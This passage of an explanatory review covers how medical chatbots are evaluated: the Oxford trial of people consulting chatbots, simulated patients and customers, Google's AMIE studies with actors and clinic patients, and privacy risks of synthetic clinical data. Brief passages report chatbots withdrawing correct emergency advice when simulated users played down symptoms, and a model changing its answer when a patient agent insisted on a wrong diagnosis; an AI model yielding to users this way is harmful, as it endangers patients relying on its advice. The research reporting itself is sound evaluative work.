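Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions that the chatbots had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the vignette | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right disposition when given the vignette |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

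On average, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. So in about 26 of every 100 cases, the chatbot failed to name a condition that it could have named from the full vignette. In at least another 34, the chatbot named a relevant condition but the participant's final answer didn't include one.

Participants were partly responsible for the earlier loss. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants added symptoms later in seven of these but not in the other nine. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and one recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

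Small differences in wording could also change the advice. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant told GPT-4o about "the worst headache ever", which had come on suddenly with a stiff neck, and GPT-4o replied that this was an emergency. Another sent a very similar message, and GPT-4o suggested that it was a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room.

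The later loss happened because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have worked almost as well. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions.

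Exam questions do not detect either loss. The models also answered 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% on a topic where their users scored below 20%.

### GPT-4o in place of the participants

The researchers had registered their plan for the human experiment in advance. They later added a version in which GPT-4o replaced every participant. Using instructions adapted from earlier research on simulated patients, they told GPT-4o that it had no medical knowledge, should describe its symptoms briefly in everyday language, and must not invent any. It then consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. Ten runs of each combination of ten vignettes and three chatbots produced 300 conversations.

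The patient agents chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Both figures are well above the human ones, by at least 26 percentage points for conditions. The disposition score almost equals the 56.3% that the chatbots achieved alone, so consulting through a patient agent did not make the decision harder. GPT-4o also has extensive medical knowledge regardless of its instructions, and it may have used that knowledge to choose its final answers.

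A simulation that always overstated success by the same amount would still be useful, because developers could subtract the excess and see which cases cause trouble. To test this, Bean and colleagues plotted the ten vignettes for each chatbot, with the patient agents' accuracy on one axis and people's accuracy on the other, and fitted a straight line. The slope is the average number of points by which human accuracy rises for each extra point of simulated accuracy. With a slope of 1, a vignette 10 points easier for patient agents would also be 10 points easier for people, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated score did not help predict the human one.

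| Chatbot | Slope for dispositions | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For GPT-4o, every 10 extra points in simulation corresponded to only 3.3 extra points among people on dispositions, and to no gain on conditions. The margins of error are wide because each estimate is based on ten vignettes, but even the highest upper limit is 6.2 extra points among people for every 10 in simulation.

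The low slopes for dispositions may understate the simulation's ability to tell hard vignettes from easy ones. The patient agents' scores were mostly 0% or 100%, while averages over dozens of people tend to fall in between. If people got 30% right on every vignette that the agents always failed and 63% right on every vignette that the agents always passed, the slope would be only 0.33, even though the simulation had separated the hard vignettes from the easy ones perfectly. For conditions, the slope of about zero makes such an ability unlikely.

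The trial also could not show whether simulation ranks chatbots correctly, which many developers want to know, because it tested only three and their users did about equally well on dispositions.

### Ten runs with the same result

For dispositions, 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and vignette came out all right or all wrong in ten runs. People were correct 43.0% of the time overall. If each run had succeeded independently with that probability, the chance of ten identical outcomes would be

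0.43¹⁰ + 0.57¹⁰ ≈ 0.0002 + 0.0036 ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4%. Among 30 combinations, even one would be unlikely.

This is only a rough baseline, because the vignettes differ in difficulty. If 95% of people got an easy one right, ten answers would all be correct about 60% of the time. But for 26 of 30 combinations to be unanimous, the chance of a correct answer in a typical combination would have to be about 98.6% or about 1.4%. Bean and colleagues found that people's answers varied much more than that.

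The likely reason is that one model with one set of instructions describes a vignette nearly the same way every time. *The Average Patient* found the same lack of variety in answers to psychiatric questionnaires. A real headache patient might not mention their stiff neck, and the advice might depend on whether they do. If GPT-4o always mentions it, ten runs repeat essentially the same conversation.

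Repeating the runs therefore adds little information. The researchers report a margin of error of 5.6 points for the patient agents' 57.3%, treating all 300 conversations as independent. If the ten runs of each combination count as only one result, there are only 30 independent results, and the margin for a wider set of cases would be about 18 points. Rare failures are also easy to miss. A chatbot that gave bad advice to one in five people with a certain complaint could get a perfect score if the patient agents all described that complaint the same way.

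### Reading a discharge summary

Newer models have similar trouble with a simpler task. In *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied discharge summaries, the instructions hospitals write for patients going home. Ninety-nine people from an online panel each read three of four summaries and answered ten questions about each. Eight questions were about facts, such as whether the reader knew the diagnosis, and two were about how clear or difficult the summary was. Four language models then answered the same questions as personas who differed in age, education and other traits.

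For each question, the researchers counted the steps between the most common human answer and the model's most common answer. If people most often chose the first option and the model most often chose the third, the distance was 2. For comparison, they randomly split each group of people in half and measured the distance between the halves.

| Compared with the human group | Facts, less educated readers | Facts, more educated readers | Clarity, less educated readers | Clarity, more educated readers |
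|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| Other half of the same human group | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Every model was further from the people than the people were from one another. On factual questions, all four models matched less educated readers worst, but the difference was at most 0.19 steps, and the two halves of the less educated group also disagreed with each other slightly more. By a second measure, which uses all the answers instead of the most common one, both Claude models matched the less educated group slightly better. So the evidence for a general bias on factual questions is weak. An earlier version of the study, *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), found a larger gap with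 GPT-4, which agreed with more educated readers on 88% of factual questions and with less educated readers on 72%.

Sonnet 4.5's answers about clarity are a stronger case. When simulating less educated readers, it tended to rate the summaries as unclear, but actual less educated readers most often gave three of the four summaries the top rating for clarity. They may have understood less than they thought, but a simulation of their answers should have reflected that confidence. The model's answers seem to reflect an assumption that people without a degree would find the summaries confusing.

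The models also chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" too rarely. On three of the summaries, Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that it could identify facts such as the diagnosis or the medicines. On the same questions, 54% to 87% of people said the information was missing or they did not know. A hospital that tested its leaflets on this model could wrongly conclude that patients will find information that most of them miss.

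The researchers think their instructions contributed, because the models had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. However, "I don't know" was one of the options. When the models could reason first, Sonnet 4.5's answers came much closer to people's on the factual questions about one summary, but GPT-5.2's hardly changed. The choice of model mattered more. On the questions about finding information, Opus 4.6 agreed with the most common human answer 83% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 24%.

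The largest mismatch in the study may come from how the answers were scored. One question asked which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor, and readers could tick several. Sonnet 4.5 always answered "all of the above", while people's ticks split almost equally among fever, chest pain and shortness of breath. The researchers counted each tick as a separate vote, so nearly everyone ticking all three would produce the same split.

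### Simulated customers

The largest comparison comes from outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, which tests an AI agent on customer requests to airlines and shops. A language model usually plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, on 165 tasks such as booking a flight or returning goods, and compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the agent for both the people and the simulators.

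The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the best of them. The simulated customers made the work easier because they tended to volunteer names and order numbers at the start and, when the agent made a mistake, to politely try something else instead of complaining. Very short messages made up 29% of people's messages but only 1% of GPT-4o's when it played a customer.

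Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into a likeness score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. One part of this score bears directly on predictive validity. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

E = Σ (n/N) × |s − h|

where n is the number of tasks in a group, N is the total, and s and h are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. An E of 0.10 means that the simulator's success rates were off by 10 percentage points on average.

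In this experiment, a simulator could predict success rates well without sounding human. GPT-4o had the lowest error among the simulators in the main results, at 0.096. It predicted success rates nearly as well as another group of people would have, since comparing people with other people gave an error of 0.081. Yet its communication style was among the least human, scoring 31.5 out of 100. HumanLike-7B, a model trained specifically to sound human, had an error of 0.220.

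GPT-4o's result has limits. Averaging over groups of tasks lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a simulator can have a low E and still be wrong about individual tasks. The benchmark's definition of success is also doubtful, because people judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, which have no close equivalent to a customer's lost refund.

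### Healthy participants, old models and simple prompts

Participants in the Oxford trial did not have the conditions described in their vignettes. Bean and colleagues used vignettes to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. A frightened patient might describe a headache more carefully than a participant paid £2.25, or might panic and forget details. A real patient can also answer questions that the vignette does not cover. The true figure for patients could therefore be higher or lower than 34.5%.

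This objection weakens the comparison with patient agents much less, because the people and the agents worked from the same text. If an agent cannot predict what a healthy adult will do with a written description of symptoms, there is little reason to trust its predictions about someone who is ill. Low effort by participants is also unlikely to explain the chatbots' poor results, since the control group had the same task and did better at identifying conditions.

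The age of the models is a more serious problem. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are long obsolete, and newer models give better advice when they work alone. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six newer models chose an acceptable level of care in 81.8% of responses to 60 vignettes. The vignettes were different from the Oxford ones, so this figure is not directly comparable with Oxford's 56.3%.

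Even so, more medical knowledge could not have closed most of the gap in the Oxford trial, because the old models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full vignette. To help their users, they had to draw out the missing symptoms and make the right answer stand out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests should cover this early stage, including whether a model asks key questions before it gives advice. Newer models may well be better at this stage, but tests on ready-made vignettes cannot show that.

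Results from such tests can also be unstable. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, a figure based on four vignettes. On the same four vignettes, the six newer models' error rate ranged from 16.7% to 50.0%, depending on the question format. No published study appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with people using 2026 models, so it is unknown how much those models would help.

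The patient agents in the trial were also basic. They were told not to invent symptoms, but unlike *VeriSim*'s agents, they were not told to forget, misunderstand or withhold anything. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used more elaborate patient agents to test health chatbots in India, Kenya and South Africa. Local staff compared the personas with earlier conversations from real users and asked for changes until they found the personas representative. When these simulated users played down their symptoms, the chatbots sometimes withdrew correct emergency advice. One chatbot agreed that reduced movement of a baby at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal". The lead researchers work for the company that makes the tool, but the failure is clear from the conversation itself.

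In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed two versions of the same 30 psychiatric patients, both played by GPT-5.6 Terra. The patient agent made at least one error in 16 of the 30 interviews when it had a simple instruction to play the case, and in four when it had a structured profile that controlled its behaviour and what it disclosed. The experts' first diagnosis was right in 29 interviews with the profile, compared with 24 without it. A more accurate patient agent may therefore be easier to diagnose. If the main fault of simulation is that it makes chatbots look too good, removing the agents' errors could make that fault worse.

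Most checks on these agents measure how well they match the people they are told to play, not how well they predict what real people do. *DischargeBench* (2026), for example, had two emergency physicians talk to 48 simulated patients and rate how well each one fitted its persona and medical history.

Adding human traits can make predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one simulator, GPT-5-mini, to correct differences they had found between simulated and human customers. In a trial on 50 tasks, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its error in predicting success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

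### Simulations that predicted human results

Simulators have done better when researchers built them from records of real users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used AI assistants for maths tutoring or writing documents. Its best simulators received a profile of a user's background and writing style. Their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That is good enough to separate strong assistants from weak ones, though probably not two of similar quality. The correlation also covers only how people rated an assistant, not whether they made the right decision with its help.

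*ChatBench* (2025) is closer to the Oxford design because it measured how often people answered questions correctly with a chatbot's help. An untrained simulator greatly overestimated their success because it did not make the mistakes people make. The researchers then fine-tuned it on people's conversations about 237 questions and tested it on 159 others. The trained simulator's results were closer to people's, including in how much they differed between easy and hard questions.

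The same method could work in medicine. The Oxford researchers have published the 1,800 conversations between people and chatbots from their trial, and *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) has used some of them to rate the chatbots on communication skills expected of doctors. A team could train a patient agent on the conversations about some vignettes and test whether it predicts people's results on the rest. Ten vignettes are too few for a convincing test, so the team would need to collect conversations about more vignettes. It would also have to include newer chatbots, because an agent trained on replies to GPT-4o might not react as people do to a chatbot that asks better questions.

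## Studies with patient actors and with patients in a clinic

Google tested AMIE first on patient actors and then, in 2025, on patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE made better diagnoses than primary care physicians when both questioned actors by text chat. In the clinic, where the doctors and nurses worked in their usual way, AMIE's diagnoses were about as good as theirs, but its plans were less practical and less cost-effective.

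### AMIE and physicians with the same actors

In the first study, published in *Nature* in 2025, Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians from India and Canada. Twenty patient actors played 159 cases, each once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order. The conversations were by text chat and lasted up to 20 minutes. The researchers did not tell the actors which was which, and both AMIE and the physicians were instructed not to reveal whether they were human.

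After each chat, AMIE or the physician ranked three to ten possible diagnoses and wrote a plan. Three specialists rated each consultation without knowing who had conducted it. They rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly on how often AMIE and the physicians made things up, or on how well they judged whether a patient needed to be seen in person or by video.

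AMIE's lists were also more likely to include the right diagnosis. The physicians listed 5.36 diagnoses on average and AMIE listed ten, which gave AMIE more chances to be right. But AMIE was still more accurate when only the first diagnosis counted, so longer lists do not explain the whole difference.

To find the source of this advantage, the researchers had AMIE diagnose the same patients from transcripts of the physicians' conversations. As scored by a judge model, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those it made from its own conversations and more accurate than the physicians'. AMIE was therefore about as good as the physicians at asking questions and better at interpreting the answers. Its lead came from a skill that exam questions already measure, although simulated consultations are meant to test what those questions leave out.

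The text chat put the physicians at a disadvantage. Doctors are more used to taking a history in person, by phone or by video, and those in the study had only two practice sessions with the chat. AMIE's replies were also much longer and more structured, which may have made it seem more attentive and even helped actors guess which doctor was the machine. Tu and colleagues warn that the study does not represent usual practice, even in telemedicine. The comparison is fair for a text-only service.

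Actors fix some of the faults of patient agents, because a person can misread a question or lose patience. But an actor still works from a script with a known answer. These actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who probably described symptoms more clearly than most patients would. Only about 13 of the 159 cases involved no new disease, although primary care consists largely of ruling disease out.

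### Later studies with actors

Google then extended AMIE to other kinds of consultation. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for care over several visits, which must account for how a disease progresses, how well treatment works and which medicines are safe. In consultations with patient actors, AMIE was comparable to primary care physicians and better in some respects.

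Another version, g-AMIE, takes the patient's history but gives no individual medical advice. It sends its diagnoses and plan to a physician, who can revise them. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* reports that the supervising physicians preferred g-AMIE's work to that of other physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who followed the same procedure. It also advises caution about the comparison because Google designed the procedure for an AI and the human clinicians had no training in it, a problem much like the one with the text chat.

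Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, announced a version of AMIE that holds live video consultations, again in simulated settings. Video is closer to how doctors normally see patients remotely, so it should make comparisons with doctors fairer.

### The clinic in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Google's parent company funded the study. The preprint appeared in March 2026, and *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the journal version in October.

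The patients had booked urgent but non-emergency appointments. Up to five days beforehand, each patient described the problem to AMIE by text chat. AMIE asked questions, summarized what it had understood so the patient could correct it, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary. Most of the clinicians were physicians, including many still in training, and a few were nurse practitioners.

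A physician watched every chat live over a video call, with the patient's screen shared and the physician's own camera off. The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- someone seemed in immediate danger of harm
- the conversation with AMIE caused the patient significant distress
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

Afterwards, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes that AMIE had made.

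The systems in the clinic and *Nature* studies were both called AMIE, but they used different models. The earlier AMIE was a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on medical data and self-play. The clinic version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning, so its results are not evidence on whether self-play training helps with real patients. Simulation played a smaller part in the clinic version, as the developers used conversations with patient agents, along with advice from clinicians, to refine its instructions. After 50 patients, they switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE had become too slow.

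The study was single-arm, meaning that every patient used AMIE and there was no comparison group. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it therefore cannot measure whether AMIE improves care. Clinicians returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript. In the other 44, they found the transcript helpful in 33. In interviews, some clinicians compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student.

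### Why there are two patient counts

The preprint's summary counts 100 patients, while accounts of the *Lancet* paper count 98. Both figures come from the same group.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent appointments at the clinic during the study | 1,452 |
| Patients who agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Patients who signed the form and started with AMIE | 114 |
| Patients who finished the chat | 100 |
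| Patients who also attended the appointment | 98 |

One of the last two patients could not have her video appointment because she was outside Massachusetts and state law did not allow it. The other had recovered. Neither came to harm. The preprint's safety result covers all 100 patients, and its diagnostic results cover the 98 who had appointments.

Of the 14 patients who started but did not finish, 12 dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the study's procedure. The other two wanted help with something other than the complaint in their booking. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern, and the study excluded both. A simulation built from the booking records would not have included these concerns, because each patient agent would have described the booked complaint.

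### What no safety stops can show

The supervisors did not stop any of the 98 chats. That is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a failure that happens once in every 50 or 100 chats.

Suppose that each chat has the same chance, p, of needing a stop, and that one chat does not affect another. The chance that a single chat passes without a stop is 1 − p, so the chance that all 98 do is (1 − p)⁹⁸. The 95% limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

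(1 − p)⁹⁸ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/98) ≈ 0.03

So a true rate of up to about 3% is compatible with the result. Lower rates would often produce no stops at all.

| True rate of stops | Chance of seeing none in 98 chats |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.7% |

Using all 100 completed chats barely changes the limit. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of chats, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 chats without a stop.

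The 3% limit applies to stops, not to mistakes or harm. If the supervisors recognized only half of the dangerous chats, the limit for dangerous chats would be about 6%. They could also leave less urgent mistakes until the conversation afterwards, and these would not count as stops.

The supervisors did step in a few times in other ways, and the preprint describes three cases. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement.

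Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, calls these additions frequent. Six in 98 is about 6%, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 13%. Whether that is frequent depends on the mistake. A clinician can easily spot a wrong date for an operation at the appointment, but advice on when to go to an emergency department matters most before then. Two of the three cases in the preprint concerned emergencies, which is a reason to test emergency advice separately.

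### What supervision and exclusions leave out

The study tested AMIE with a physician watching, and every patient saw a clinician soon afterwards. A service without live supervision would lack the first protection, and a chatbot that people use instead of a doctor would lack both. The patients also knew that someone was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a model's answers less safe. Manoranjan and colleagues found that a patient agent could change a model's answer by insisting on a wrong diagnosis, but the clinic study offered little chance to see whether real patients have the same effect.

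The exclusions limit the result further. Clinic staff had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers also left out patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, did not have English as their main language, or could not use a laptop or desktop computer. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but 51% of the participants were under 50.

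The 3% limit does not apply to the excluded groups. No patient in the study needed to go to an emergency department, so none of the 98 chats could have shown AMIE missing such a patient. With zero relevant chats, (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for any p, so the study is compatible with any rate of missed emergencies. AMIE's instructions may work well in emergencies, but this study could not test that.

### Diagnoses and plans in the clinic

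Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patient's records to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The final diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and first in 56%.

The 90% therefore applies to a list of possible diagnoses for a clinician to consider, rather than a diagnosis that a patient could act on. In the Oxford trial, participants often failed to pick the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions. The clinic study did not test whether patients could do this, because a clinician made the decision. AMIE's confidence would not have helped patients much either, because it rose during the conversation whether or not the list was right, and it did not predict accuracy.

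The final diagnoses were also less certain than a vignette's reference answer. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, often because the problem went away by itself. The clinicians had also usually seen AMIE's list. If AMIE put a tension headache first, the clinician might record a tension headache, and if the pain then stopped, the records would contain no evidence that either was wrong. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the transcript, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Such influence could have raised AMIE's score slightly. Its accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 cases with a confirming test, although the difference was not significant and those cases may have been harder.

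Brodeur and colleagues also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians'. Eight physicians, three for each case, rated them without being told whose work they were reading. Their ratings of the quality of the diagnoses and the safety and appropriateness of the plans did not differ significantly between AMIE and the clinicians, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE's plans were for research only, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them.

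The clinicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues think this lack of information led AMIE to consider more diagnoses, which made its plans more expensive. For example, a doctor who cannot listen to a patient's chest has good reason to keep pneumonia on the list of possible diagnoses and order an X-ray.

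The raters could often tell AMIE's lists and plans from the clinicians', even though the researchers had cut the lists to equal length and put the plans in the same format. They guessed who had written what in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance. A rater's preference for human doctors or for AI could therefore have affected the scores. With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference does not establish that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good.

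### How the clinic compared with the simulations

Most of what AMIE did well with actors it also did well with patients, but its lead over human clinicians disappeared.

| Aspect | In simulation | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Better than physicians' | No significant difference from clinicians' |
| Plans | Better than physicians' | Similar in safety and appropriateness, worse in practicality and cost |
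| Conversation, as rated by physicians | Better than physicians' | Very good, with higher scores than in an earlier actor study |
| Conversation, as rated by patients or actors | Better than physicians' on 25 of 26 measures | Mostly good, but lower than actors' ratings |
| Trust | High ratings from actors | Fewer than half found AMIE honest and trustworthy or trusted it to keep information private |
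| People with limited English | Less accurate with patient agents | Not tested |
| Emergencies | Decisions to refer patients on were about as good as physicians' | Not tested |

The difference in trust is unsurprising because, unlike actors describing an invented illness, patients who type their medical details into a Google system are disclosing private information. Better acting would not fully remove this difference, so developers have to ask real patients whether they will trust a system.

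Patients' general attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed more positive after the appointment. However, they filled in the second questionnaire after a physician had discussed the chat with them and corrected any errors, so some of the improvement may be due to the physician.

The reason AMIE lost its lead in diagnosis is less clear. Unlike in the *Nature* study, the patients were real, AMIE ran on a newer model, and the clinicians could work normally. The newer model should have helped AMIE, so it is unlikely to be the reason. The clinicians' working conditions probably account for much of the change, since they could now examine the patient and read the patient's record and AMIE's notes. Real patients may also be harder for AMIE to diagnose than actors, but the study cannot separate that effect from the others.

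So the actor study could have been accurate about AMIE and still given the wrong impression of how it compares with doctors. Microsoft's comparison of MAI-DxO with physicians has a similar weakness, because the physicians also had to work through a text chat.

The clinic study could also be used to test patient agents. Researchers could turn the 98 patients' records into vignettes, have patient agents act them out with the same version of AMIE, and compare the results with those from the clinic. If AMIE found the final diagnosis in nearly all the simulated cases, or failed on different patients, the simulation would be a poor predictor of AMIE's performance in the clinic. The model and the medical facts would be the same, so the most likely cause of any difference would be the patient agents' behaviour. With the patients' permission, researchers could also check the clinic transcripts to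 see which facts the patients volunteered and which AMIE had to ask for.

### Other systems that talk to patients

Several other medical chatbots have reached real patients, usually with less intensive supervision than AMIE. Brodeur and colleagues describe how some of them work.

| System | What it does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocratic AI's agents | Low-risk tasks that do not include diagnosis | The agents hand patients over to nurses when necessary |
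| Mo, from the company Alan | Answers health questions | A physician rates each reply within 15 minutes |
| Therabot | Provides mental health support | Staff monitor all replies and contact the patient if one is inappropriate or there is a safety concern |
| An AI for virtual urgent care | Takes a history and suggests diagnoses and plans | Clinicians review the transcripts, and a physician approves any prescription |

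Early results from such systems are mostly encouraging. Mo's conversations were generally safe, and in another study, patients who talked to a language model before seeing a specialist had more efficient consultations. An older symptom checker from Babylon Health, which worked without this kind of supervision, varied in accuracy and raised concerns about missed diagnoses.

The systems' safety records are hard to compare because their supervisors catch different problems at different times. AMIE's supervisor could step in before the patient acted on a bad reply. With Mo, a patient could have up to 15 minutes to act on a bad reply before a physician rated it. A low rate of interventions could therefore mean that the chatbot rarely makes mistakes or that its supervisors rarely notice them in time.

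A clinic could test whether a chatbot helps patients by randomly assigning half of them to talk to AMIE before their appointment, then comparing the two groups' diagnoses, test costs and emergency visits. The trial would have to be much larger than the Boston study. If 80% of patients normally got the right diagnosis and AMIE raised that to 85%, the trial would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say that larger studies with comparison groups are the next step.

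## Ethics of making and using synthetic clinical data

Researchers can expose simulated patients to risks that no ethics board would allow for real ones, and hospitals can share synthetic records more freely than real ones. But synthetic data can still expose the people whose records were used to make it, misrepresent groups of patients or be mistaken for real evidence. The privacy risk depends mostly on the source material. A model trained on a hospital's discharge summaries may endanger patients' privacy, while one that writes cases from a textbook doesn't endanger any particular patient's privacy.

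### The case for invented patients

Some tests are acceptable only because no real people take part. The therapy chatbot described earlier was deliberately cruel, and no ethics board would have let researchers try it on 30 real people with alcohol use disorder.

A generator can also produce cases of rare diseases on demand, whereas a hospital may see too few to test an AI system. Google used simulation to train AMIE on conditions missing from its real transcripts.

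Synthetic data is also easier to share. Nature's *Synthetic data can benefit medical research* (2025) reports that supporters attribute this partly to a lower risk of identifying study participants. Sharing lets a university with no hospital of its own work on medical AI, and lets other teams check a published result on the same cases. The World Health Organization's report on ethics review, *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), adds that synthetic records could help balance a data set that has too few patients from some groups.

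### How a model memorizes a patient

Many patient agents are based on a real person's record. AgentClinic's hospital cases, for example, come from MIMIC, a group of databases of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. De-identification removes names, addresses and similar details but leaves the medical history. An unusual history can identify someone to a neighbour or employer who knows part of it, and the patient agent repeats that history to anyone who asks about it.

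Training a model on records adds the risk that it will memorize passages and reproduce them. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models short passages from a data set and checking whether they continued with at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. Llama 2, a general-purpose model, did so for 0.10% of passages from MIMIC-III, compared with 15.32% for Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained on those records.

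The researchers also fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the identifying details that US privacy rules cover. A manual review of 200 outputs found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive details, including family relationships and highly sensitive diagnoses.

A model that outputs metformin for a diabetic patient may have memorized that patient's record, or it may only have learned that most diabetics take the drug. To distinguish memorization from medical knowledge, Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, assign random markers, called canaries, to individual patients before training. Medical knowledge doesn't help a model guess a random marker, so a model that links one to the right patient must have memorized the record.

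Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested whether removing identifiers from training records reduces leaks. They added 100 canaries to 5,000 invented records. Each canary was a fake patient taking a drug that does not exist, such as "Mabsartinib". An automatic filter replaced names and addresses with placeholders but left the drugs. Models trained on the filtered records generally leaked the drug names about as readily as models trained on the originals. For a real patient, the equivalent of the fake drug might be a rare diagnosis or an unusual operation.

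### An attack on synthetic discharge summaries

Synthetic text can reveal whose records were used to train the generator, even if it repeats nothing word for word. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a patient's record tries to work out whether it was in the training data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well a cancer treatment will work. All the patients in its training data have cancer, so anyone who can show that a person's record was included learns that the person has cancer.

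In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attacker can tell from released synthetic text whether a person's record was in the training data. One of their four data sets was 604 hospital discharge summaries. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on part of it and had the model write synthetic summaries, then repeated this 100 times, including a target patient's summary in the training data about half the time. The attack compared the target's summary with the synthetic ones on 32 measures, such as how many strings of characters they shared.

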